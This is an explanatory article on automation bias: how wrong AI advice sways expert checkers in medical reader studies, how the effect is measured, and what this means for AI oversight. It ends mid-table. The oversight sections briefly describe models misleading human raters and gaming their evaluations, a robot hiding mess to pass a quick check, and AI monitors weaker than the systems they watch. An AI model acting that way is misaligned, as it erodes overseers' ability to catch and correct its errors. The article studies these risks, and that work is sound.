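# How wrong AI advice sways expert checkers, and what this means for oversight

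## Why oversight depends on experts noticing AI mistakes

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces and correcting its mistakes. People do much of this work, and technical subjects require specialists, such as a physician who reads a chatbot's medical advice, an engineer who reviews generated code, or a radiologist who looks at a scan with a program's assessment beside it. Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people who work with automated aids tend to accept the output with too little checking, even against contrary evidence, a tendency they call automation bias. If it affects specialists in their own fields, an expert's approval of an AI output is less reliable than it seems. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments to measure how much less, mostly in medicine, by giving specialists AI advice that was sometimes wrong and counting how often they followed it.

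### Where the expert comes in

The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, introduced it with the example of an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants work that would satisfy someone who spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the robot learns from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug passes that check but would fail a full inspection. In this example, supervisors lack time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on supervisors' lack of ability, since the systems may be better than they are at most of the skills a task needs.

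Experts check AI answers at several stages, including training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Approving a wrong answer therefore does more harm than missing a single mistake, because the model learns from the approval. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard the rating can be. A user asks whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The model's answer weighs the risk of stroke against the risk of internal bleeding. It sounds sensible, but even an experienced doctor needs time and close attention to judge whether it is right.

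*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides problems with human raters into tractable ones, such as mistakes from too little time, attention or care, and fundamental ones. People judge difficult tasks badly even with perfect information and extended time, and a model's output can mislead them, which lets the model game their evaluations. The paper counts both problems as fundamental. A rater who has the time and knowledge but is swayed by the answer itself has been misled, even if the model did not aim to mislead anyone.

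Experts also set the standard when researchers evaluate an oversight method. In a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers pick a task at which a model beats ordinary people but not specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the specialists then judge the results. Bowman and colleagues treat the specialists' evaluation as the upper bound on the quality of supervision. If the specialists shift towards the model's answers while grading, both the model and the oversight method look better than they are.

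Once an AI system is in use, the expert's role is mostly to approve its output, as when a clinician signs a report or an engineer accepts code. This is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. Anthropic has reported that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that the model does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite that figure and object that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also relies on competent overseers, requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do. Bengio and colleagues call human oversight essential in some safety-critical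 applications, but say that automation bias and the slowness of human decisions limit it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, raises the same concern about automation bias in national security and military operations.

Developers have other AI systems do part of the checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that human oversight costs too much to cover every action of a powerful model, so a cheaper AI judge scores outputs in training and an AI monitor watches them in use. These judges are less accurate than careful human oversight, though, and usually weaker than the systems they oversee. Other proposals still rely on human judgement, but less directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes two: debate, in which two AI agents argue for and against a claim and a human judge weighs their arguments,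 and recursive reward modelling, in which a chain of learned evaluators ultimately depends on human judgement.

### The assumption

All of these arrangements assume that an expert who would judge a case correctly on their own will still do so after seeing the AI's answer.

The assumption that experts will notice AI mistakes is about single cases well within their competence, which makes it narrower than the usual worries about oversight. Much of the scalable oversight literature is about outputs too difficult for any person to judge, while Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before outputs become that difficult. If the assumption failed in cases experts can judge, it would be odd to rely on it for harder work.

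There are reasons to expect that experts will miss some AI mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that in realistic settings a judge will often see the model's output before or during the evaluation, or at least guess what it is. The judge may also start out believing that the model is very capable, since otherwise nobody would be paying for the evaluation. They add that researchers have studied automation bias widely in other fields but rarely in work on scalable oversight, which is why much of the relevant evidence comes from outside AI safety.

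Oversight depends on how well the expert does on the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and an expert working alone is right in 90. An expert who agrees with the system every time will be right in 95, and a patient should prefer that. But this expert catches none of the system's five mistakes, and so contributes nothing as a check on it. The average performance of expert and AI together, which is what a hospital buying software cares about, can therefore improve while oversight gets worse.

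### Automation bias and its relatives

A doctor who sees a program's "no fracture" label on an X-ray, glances at the image and moves on shows automation bias, whether or not the label is right. When the label is wrong, this bias can lead to a commission error, which is a mistake that comes from following wrong advice. For example, a program marks a harmless shadow on a lung scan as a tumour, and the radiologist orders a biopsy. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, such as when a program marks one nodule and the radiologist overlooks another that is unmarked. The two errors are harder to tell apart when a program grades every case. If it labels a cancer benign and the radiologist agrees, the cancer is missed, but this is a commission error because the radiologist followed wrong advice.

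Anchoring is the pull of a suggested answer on a person's own estimate, even when the suggestion is wrong. For example, a pathologist who would have put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 30% might see 60% on the screen and settle on 45%. They have not accepted the program's answer and may well feel they resisted it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974 using anchors irrelevant to the question, so it does not depend on trust in a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, follows earlier work and treats anchoring on machine advice as one aspect of automation bias.

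Overreliance means following wrong advice, as when a dermatologist drops a correct diagnosis of melanoma because an app rates the mole harmless. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a dermatologist dismisses the app's correct warning. Anyone who proposes a remedy has to consider both errors, because making experts suspicious of all advice would reduce overreliance but also lead them to reject good advice.

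The study of automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied how people use cockpit computers that plot fuel-efficient routes and detect faults. The industry had introduced this automation to reduce human error, but the two researchers suspected that it also created new kinds of error. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. They defined the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly searching for information.

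Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a simple version of the experiment. Students responded to 100 events on a simulated flight display. Some had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others its instruction contradicted the other instruments. The same screen showed everything students needed to avoid these mistakes. Another group worked without the aid, which gave a baseline for omission errors, where students missed an event. There was no baseline for commission errors, where students followed a wrong instruction, because that group had no aid to follow. Skitka also distinguished two ways a person might go wrong, by never looking at the other instruments or by looking and then discounting them.

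Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later brought these strands together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review centred on attention. Until then, researchers had mostly treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated process when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap, and that both arise from an interplay between the person, the situation and the automation. If the problem is a shortage of attention, expertise does not obviously protect against it, because a specialist may know exactly what a contradicting sign means and still examine it less closely than they would have without the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey hold that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This is a strong claim, and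 the medical experiments bear on it directly.

### Reader studies, and why they are medical

Most of those experiments are reader studies. The researchers assemble a fixed set of cases, usually images, for which they know the correct answer from a biopsy, the patient's later course or a panel of senior specialists. Several specialists, called readers, then judge the cases without AI advice (the unaided reading) and with it, either in separate sessions or in separate groups. To study wrong advice, the researchers can insert it on purpose (planted errors) or use mistakes that a working system made by itself (natural errors).

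In a typical study, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches of stained tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI prediction shown, after a two-week break that gave them time to forget the images. Half of the patches in each session had a time limit, to imitate the pressure of routine work. Because every expert judged every patch with and without the AI, the researchers could distinguish mistakes caused by the AI from mistakes the experts would have made anyway.

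The setting is artificial. Readers know that no patient depends on their answer, and researchers often choose cases so that disease or bad advice is far more common than in everyday practice.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine because it is practical to study. Its specialists have formal training and years of experience that researchers can record. Many of its questions have answers that can be confirmed, for example by biopsy, whereas no such test can show whether an AI-written research plan is sound. Medical AI tools are also already in daily use, so the experiments resemble real work. Even so, Rosbach and colleagues describe studies of automation bias and anchoring among medical experts as scarce. The results also carry over less directly to checking a long program or a chain of argument, which involves much more than checking a verdict on a single image.

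### Reading the results of a mammogram study

Several of the experiments use mammograms, which are X-ray images for breast cancer screening. Radiologists grade them on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which the American College of Radiology maintains.

| BI-RADS category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete assessment | More images, or comparison with older ones |
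| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign, at most a 2% chance of cancer | Repeat imaging, usually after six months |
| 4 | Suspicious, a chance between 2% and 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer, at least 95% | Biopsy |
| 6 | Known cancer, biopsy already positive | Treatment |

Some changes in rating matter more than others. If an AI suggestion moves a radiologist's rating from 1 to 2, nothing changes for the patient, but a move from 4 to 3 replaces a biopsy with a wait of several months.

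Other studies reduce the verdict to yes or no and report two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader correctly clears. If 40 of 100 mammograms show cancer, a radiologist who flags 36 of those 40 and clears 48 of the other 60 has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Neither number means much alone, since a reader who flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

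Wrong advice can lower either sensitivity or specificity. If an AI persuades this radiologist to clear four more women who have cancer, sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity does not change. If it instead persuades the radiologist to flag four more healthy women, specificity falls to about 73% and sensitivity does not change. Overall accuracy drops from 84% to 80% in both cases, but in the first, four more women have an undetected cancer, and in the second, four more have a biopsy they did not need.

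## How the studies measure the pull of wrong advice

The mammogram example takes it as given that the AI caused the extra mistakes. Researchers have to infer from experts' answers whether the AI caused a mistake, and they do this in different ways. One study might report that wrong advice caused errors in 6% of decisions and another that experts accepted 70% of the wrong advice they saw, even if the experts in both behaved identically. To compare the experiments, readers need to know how researchers designed each one and which total they divided by.

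### Choices in the design

Planted errors give researchers the most control. They can choose which cases come with wrong advice, and they can show the same image with right advice to one reader and wrong advice to another, so that the image cannot explain a difference in the answers. But an invented error may not resemble the mistakes of a working program. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found that 12 relied on simulated systems, which may not behave as real ones would.

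Natural errors avoid that problem, which is why Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists the output of a working cell detector. But a blurred scan or an unusual tumour can mislead both the program and the expert, so the cases with wrong advice are often cases the expert would have found hard anyway.

Researchers also need a baseline for the experts' performance. Unaided readings of the same cases show whether experts do worse with wrong advice than with none. Some studies use a different baseline. The mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) discusses in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared wrong suggestions with right ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received some erroneous recommendations with physicians whose recommendations contained no errors.

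These comparisons cannot distinguish harm from bad advice from the lack of help that good advice would have given. If physicians are right 80% of the time without advice, 90% with good advice and 80% with bad advice, the trial will show a 10-point deficit even though the bad advice did no damage. Sánchez treats results from trials without the necessary comparison as signals to investigate rather than demonstrated effects.

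The pathology study tested the same experts with and without AI, which helps when only a couple of dozen specialists will take part. But people's estimates can change between the two sessions even if the AI has no influence. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for genetic testing. A pathologist whose estimate drifts from 24% to 27% over two weeks would therefore switch between correct and incorrect, regardless of the AI's advice.

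An AI-second design largely avoids this, since the expert records an answer, sees the advice and answers again straight away. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, measured change this way. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points from readers' first answers when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. However, someone who has just committed to an answer may be harder to sway than someone who saw the advice at the start. In an AI-first design, the expert gives no answer before seeing the advice, so researchers cannot observe a change of mind and have to compare the answers with those from another session or another group.

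The share of wrong advice also matters, partly because it affects how the experts behave. In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) found that earlier studies rarely reported how reliable their systems were. Goddard's experiment used a system that was wrong 30% of the time, based on an aviation study which suggested that users grow more watchful and the bias fades when reliability falls below 70%. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, also 30%.

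A good commercial product errs much less often than the AI in these experiments, so its users have less reason to be suspicious. The experiments may therefore understate how readily experts accept its mistakes. This is hard to test directly, because if the AI is wrong in one case in 20, an expert who reads 40 scans will see only two errors.

### One expert, one hundred cases

Suppose an expert checks 100 X-rays for a fracture, answering yes or no, then sees an AI's answer and decides again. The AI is right on 80 X-rays and wrong on 20. The errors are the AI's own, not planted by researchers, so those 20 X-rays are also harder than average for the expert.

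| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right before advice | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Expert right after advice | 76 | 6 | 82 |

Whenever the expert changes an answer, they switch to the AI's. The expert corrects eight mistakes because of good advice and abandons six correct answers because of bad advice. In the other eight cases where the AI is wrong, the expert had already made the same mistake.

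Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but the measures of wrong advice are less reassuring.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | 95% − 30% = 65 points |
| Loss against unaided reading | Unaided accuracy on the wrong-advice cases minus accuracy on the same cases with advice | 60% − 30% = 30 points |
| Following rate | Final answers that match wrong advice / all cases with wrong advice | 14 / 20 = 70% |
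| Negative consultation rate, over all cases | Right answers that turn wrong after wrong advice / all cases | 6 / 100 = 6% |
| Negative consultation rate, over wrong-advice cases | The same switches / cases with wrong advice | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Negative consultation rate, over cases the expert had right | The same switches / wrong-advice cases with a right first answer | 6 / 12 = 50% |
| Weight of advice, for wrong advice | Average of (F − I) / (A − I) | 0.5 |

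The accuracy gap is large because it combines three effects. Without AI, the expert scores 85% on the 80 easier cases and 60% on the 20 harder ones, so 25 of the 65 points reflect difficulty. Good advice adds another 10 points by raising accuracy on the easier cases. The remaining 30 points are the accuracy lost to wrong advice, compared with unaided reading.

Published terms do little to distinguish the measures because researchers use "overreliance" for at least three of them. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, it means being wrong when the AI is wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), it means the following rate. These two measures coincide when the only answers are yes and no, but a physician choosing among dozens of diagnoses can also be wrong in a way the AI never suggested. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the word only when people start with the right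 answer and give it up after wrong advice. It adds that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice already agree. By that standard, only 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions can show how easily the expert gives way.

### Weight of advice

The weight of advice suits answers on a scale, such as a dose or a percentage. It equals (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the first estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. In the earlier example of anchoring, the pathologist moved from 30% to 45% after seeing 60%, so the weight of advice was 15/30, or 0.5.

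The fracture example fits the same formula if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. When the first answer matches the advice, the formula divides by zero, so those cases are excluded. This leaves 12 cases with wrong advice, each with a weight of 1 if the expert switches and 0 if not. The expert switches in 6 of them, so the average weight is 0.5. With right advice, the expert switches in 8 of 12 cases, an average of 0.67, so the expert distinguishes only slightly between good and bad advice.

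Estimates can also fall outside the expected range. If the pathologist ends at 75%, beyond the advice, the weight is 1.5, and if the pathologist moves away from it to 15%, the weight is −0.5. Researchers often cut such values back to 1 or 0. Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version, |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|), which always lies between 0 and 1. This version ignores direction, so a pathologist who drops from 30% to 15% scores 0.25, the same as one who moves a quarter of the way towards the advice. Because any movement counts, ordinary variation between two sessions also produces a score above zero.

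A high weight is not necessarily a mistake. According to earlier work cited by Rosbach and colleagues, a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI support gave it about 0.54. For oversight, it is more useful to compare how much weight the same experts give to good and bad advice, because experts who spot errors should give bad advice much less weight.

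### What the percentages divide by

Goddard's experiment shows how much the measured effect of wrong advice depends on the denominator. Twenty-six general practitioners each prescribed for 20 written patient scenarios, then saw a simulated program's advice and could change their prescription. Of the 520 prescriptions, 262 were right before the advice and 303 afterwards. The practitioners changed a right prescription to a wrong one 27 times, which is 5.2% of all cases. Goddard also reports this as 17.3% of the 156 cases that came with wrong advice.

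Both figures include cases in which the practitioner was wrong from the start and so had no right answer to abandon. The thesis does not report how often practitioners were right at first in the 156 cases. But scenarios were given right or wrong advice at random, so it is reasonable to assume that they were right in about half, as they were overall. The 27 switches would then be about a third of the cases in which the practitioner was right at first. The result could therefore be 5%, 17% or roughly 34%, depending on which cases are counted.

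A weakness of the first of these rates is that it depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the fracture example, the expert abandons half of the right answers that wrong advice contradicts. If the AI were wrong on 10 cases instead of 20, with everything else in proportion, the expert would make three such switches and the rate over all cases would fall from 6% to 3%. At 40 wrong cases it would be 12%, although the expert is equally easy to sway each time. The pathology study's rate of about 7% (38 of 560 estimates) is also a share of all AI-assisted estimates, although only about half of the program's outputs were highly accurate.

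The same problem affects figures for how often people reject advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was wrong in a quarter of trials, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Overrides therefore introduced more than twice as many mistakes as they corrected, mostly because there was three times as much correct advice to override. As a share of each type of advice, participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice. They were somewhat better than chance at choosing when to disagree, but still accepted most of the errors.

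Each denominator has its use. A hospital that wants to know how many patients a tool will harm should divide by all cases, because a rare error harms few patients, however persuasive it is. Someone designing an oversight process should divide by the AI mistakes that an expert would have caught alone, to find what share the expert still catches after seeing the AI's answer. The expert in the example still catches 6 out of 12.

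### Mistakes the expert would have made anyway

The following rate has a different problem because it includes mistakes the expert would have made without the AI. The expert in the example gave the AI's wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, but had already given it in eight of them before seeing the advice. In an AI-first study, those eight would be indistinguishable from the six in which the AI changed the expert's mind. Both kinds of mistake can harm patients, but only the six are evidence of automation bias, and hiding the AI's answer would not prevent the other eight.

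Some experiments measure this baseline, and it can be high. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. *AI Knows Best?* gives an "over-reliance" rate for a control group that saw no AI suggestions. That group could not have relied on the AI, so its rate is just how often its members were wrong on the questions that the AI got wrong. The rate was significantly lower than in the groups that saw suggestions. The difference between a group's rate and the control rate measures influence better than either rate alone.

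Planting the errors changes the expert's baseline accuracy. Suppose the researchers had attached the 20 wrong answers to ordinary X-rays, on which the expert is right 80% of the time. The expert would have judged 16 of them correctly alone, and if the expert still gives in to the wrong advice in half of the disagreements, eight of those answers turn wrong. The rate of following wrong advice is then 12 out of 20, or 60%, down from 70%. Accuracy falls 40 points below unaided reading, up from 30. The two measures have moved in opposite directions, although the expert is as easy to sway as before.

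A lower following rate for planted errors is therefore not enough on its own to show that experts resist them better than natural errors, though they might if the planted errors clash with obvious evidence.

Researchers can still estimate how often advice changes minds when the control group is made up of different people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares how many people disagree with the AI on a case in two groups, one that sees its advice and one that doesn't. The acceptance rate is the proportion by which disagreement is lower in the group that sees the advice. For the 20 hard X-rays, suppose 60% of unaided experts disagree with the AI, against 30% of those who see its answer. Disagreement is half as common, so the acceptance rate is 50%, the same as the rate calculated from the expert's own switches.

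However, the estimate depends on how *Beyond AI advice* counts some cases. It counts a case as zero if the people with advice moved away from the AI's answer. Some of that movement will be due to chance differences between the people with advice and those without it. Removing these differences while keeping the ones that favor the AI's answer pushes the average up. Cases in which every unaided person already agreed with the AI also count as zero, which pulls the average down.

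### The older summary figures

People still cite two figures that predate the current generation of AI, both from Goddard's systematic review of 74 studies. The first is that negative consultations, in which a clinician abandons a correct answer after consulting a source, occur in 6 to 11% of cases. This range covers the separate results of four studies, each of which calculated its rate over all of its cases. In the study with the lowest rate, from 1999, physicians who consulted a diagnostic program lost a correct diagnosis in 6% of cases and gained one in 12%. In the study with the highest rate, clinicians chose which electronic information sources to consult, which is rather different from receiving a recommendation.

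The reports did not say how often the systems were wrong, so nobody can use the range to work out how often people gave in to wrong advice. A figure of 7% would mean that people gave in 70% of the time if the system erred in a tenth of cases, but 14% if it erred in half. None of the four studies had a control group for these switches either, and people sometimes abandon a right answer just by thinking again. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% fits the range, but for these reasons the match is weak support for either number.

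The other figure is a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision when the advice is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, but it appears in Goddard's thesis five years earlier. Goddard pooled four experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on spotting errors in medication orders. Each compared clinicians who received wrong computer output with clinicians who did the same kind of task without it. Clinicians made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%) with the wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

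This estimate properly accounts for the baseline, which explains most of the errors. At the control group's rate, about 180 of the 231 errors would have happened anyway, so the computer output added around 50. The increase is 26% in relative terms and about 12 percentage points in absolute terms. The 26% is not the share of wrong advice that clinicians followed, or the share of their decisions that were wrong.

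There seems to be no newer pooled estimate for medicine as a whole. Later pooled estimates cover narrower areas, such as a handful of radiology studies, and can look much larger when researchers report them as odds ratios. When errors are common, odds ratios are higher than risk ratios. Goddard's raw totals, for example, give a risk ratio of about 1.3 but an odds ratio of 1.6.

The broadest recent overview is a scoping review by Jackson and colleagues, covering work published between June 2013 and May 2025. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied without pooling the results. Only 13 of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that Jackson and colleagues counted on this point. This count is good evidence of the direction of the effect, but it doesn't measure the size.

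Most of the other studies could not have shown how strongly wrong advice sways clinicians. They usually measured accuracy. Of the 18 studies that recorded what clinicians did with the advice, eight measured general agreement with the AI and two used the weight of advice. Only two reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong. The review also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, because their results are less likely to hold for clinicians in general. The rule is sensible, but specialists are hard to recruit, and it would exclude both Goddard's study of 26 general practitioners and the study of 28 pathology experts.

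## Experiments that planted wrong advice

The same rule would exclude *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), because only 27 radiologists took part, yet Sánchez considers it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among doctors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked the radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had made up its suggestions.

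### A made-up assistant for mammograms

For the first 10 mammograms, every suggestion was right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program. The suggested category was right for 28 of the next 40 and wrong for the other 12. The radiologists could also switch a heatmap on and off.

In the trade press, AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the participants' overall experience, and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and experience with mammograms.

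| Group | Radiologists | Average experience | Average experience with mammograms | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With right advice the groups were almost indistinguishable, so a hospital that tested them on those cases alone would have thought them equally good.

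Most of the participants were radiologists who were not yet mammography specialists. The five very experienced ones are closest to the experts an oversight process would rely on. When the advice was wrong, they graded an average of between five and six of the 12 mammograms correctly, with a standard deviation of about one. Together, the five got about 27 of 60 readings right, so they were wrong more often than right, though 60 readings are too few to put much weight on the exact percentage. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers but was surprised by the effect on highly experienced ones.

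The inexperienced radiologists rated the program's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at BI-RADS grading at two. They were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. On the researchers' measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced.

These results don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The radiologists never graded the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, and the abstract doesn't mention any mammogram shown with right advice to some radiologists and wrong advice to others. The drops of 60, 57 and 37 percentage points therefore combine the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice and any difference in difficulty between the mammograms.

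In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, including Dratsch, report a related experiment with 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them in Iran and the rest in Europe. Each radiologist graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, with an AI suggestion for each breast. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong. The radiologists gave the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong, a gap of 50 points.

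In this experiment the radiologists could see the suggestion only by clicking a button, which they didn't do in 16% of the examinations. They were right in 61% of those decisions. That figure is a weak baseline for their unaided accuracy, because they chose when to skip the suggestion, and their correct answers without it were quicker than average and mostly concerned breasts that were clearly normal or clearly abnormal. If it did hold for all the images, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 33 points and right advice would have raised it by 17, so wrong advice would account for about two-thirds of the gap. Even a weak baseline of 61% makes it hard to believe that good advice produced most of the gap.

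Both experiments also counted an answer as correct only if it was the exact category. A radiologist who distrusted a suggestion still had to choose the right category from those that remained, so some of the wrong grades may have come from people who rejected the advice and then made a different mistake. An answer one category off counted as wrong even if it would not change the patient's treatment. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out category 1, which is interchangeable with category 2 in practice.

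### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial led from Lahore, avoided the problem of differing cases by giving every participant the same six. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose the six patients from written descriptions. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the patients. The other half received unaltered recommendations.

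All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Most people get less training than this before they use a chatbot at work.

The trial's main outcome is a score for diagnostic reasoning, described in the registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). For each patient, the physician names three possible diagnoses, lists the findings for and against each, picks the likeliest and proposes up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. They gave points for each part, with credit for partly correct answers.

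| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because they cover all six cases and only three contained one. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where they received the same advice, the whole difference comes from the other three, and the loss per flawed case is twice the average. By this estimate, the loss is about 23 points for the reasoning score and 29 points for the first diagnosis, or 28 and 37 with the adjusted figures.

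If the supposition is wrong, the doubled figure could be too high or too low. A physician who caught one error might have distrusted good advice on the next patient, which would lower scores on the unaltered cases and make the figure too high. Catching an error might instead have made the physician more careful, which would raise those scores and make the figure too low.

Some physicians also never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the advice affected only those who looked at it, the loss of 29 points per flawed case would be about 41 points among them. This estimate is even rougher, but it shows that the effect of reading a wrong diagnosis can be much larger than the headline difference of 14 points.

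These estimates compare wrong advice with good advice, so they don't measure the loss against unaided work. Sánchez describes a separate trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little as that, wrong advice would have lowered their scores below their unaided level by nearly the full estimated loss. But the physicians in that trial weren't tested after 20 hours of training. Better users of a chatbot may gain more from its correct answers, so more of the loss in Pakistan could be the absence of that gain.

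The trial also can't show whether the training helped. Sánchez points out that there was no untrained group, so the effect might have been larger without training. The trial does show that physicians who had recently learned to evaluate a model's output critically, and who were free to ignore it, still did markedly worse when the output contained errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), used a newer model and again planted errors in three of six cases. It tested a warning display and gave both groups the flawed advice, so it doesn't supply the missing baseline.

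### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

These results are usually attributed to trust in machines, but wrong advice from a respected colleague might have had the same effect. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 were specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

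Each physician saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but about half of the participants were told it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep learning model, and the rest were told it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both sources were described as having a record on par with experts in the field. Six of the proposed diagnoses were right and two were wrong, with invented findings to support the wrong ones. Six other radiologists had checked that the wrong advice was plausible.

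Chance determined which two X-rays carried wrong advice for each physician, so difficult images can't explain the results.

The radiologists were right 40 percentage points more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong. For the other physicians, the difference was 38 points. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy.

Gaube and colleagues also report how many physicians accepted both wrong diagnoses and how many rejected both. The rest must have accepted one, so these counts are enough to calculate the following rate.

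| | Accepted both wrong diagnoses | Accepted one | Rejected both | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28% | 44% | 28% | 50% |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 42% | 41% | 17% | 62% |

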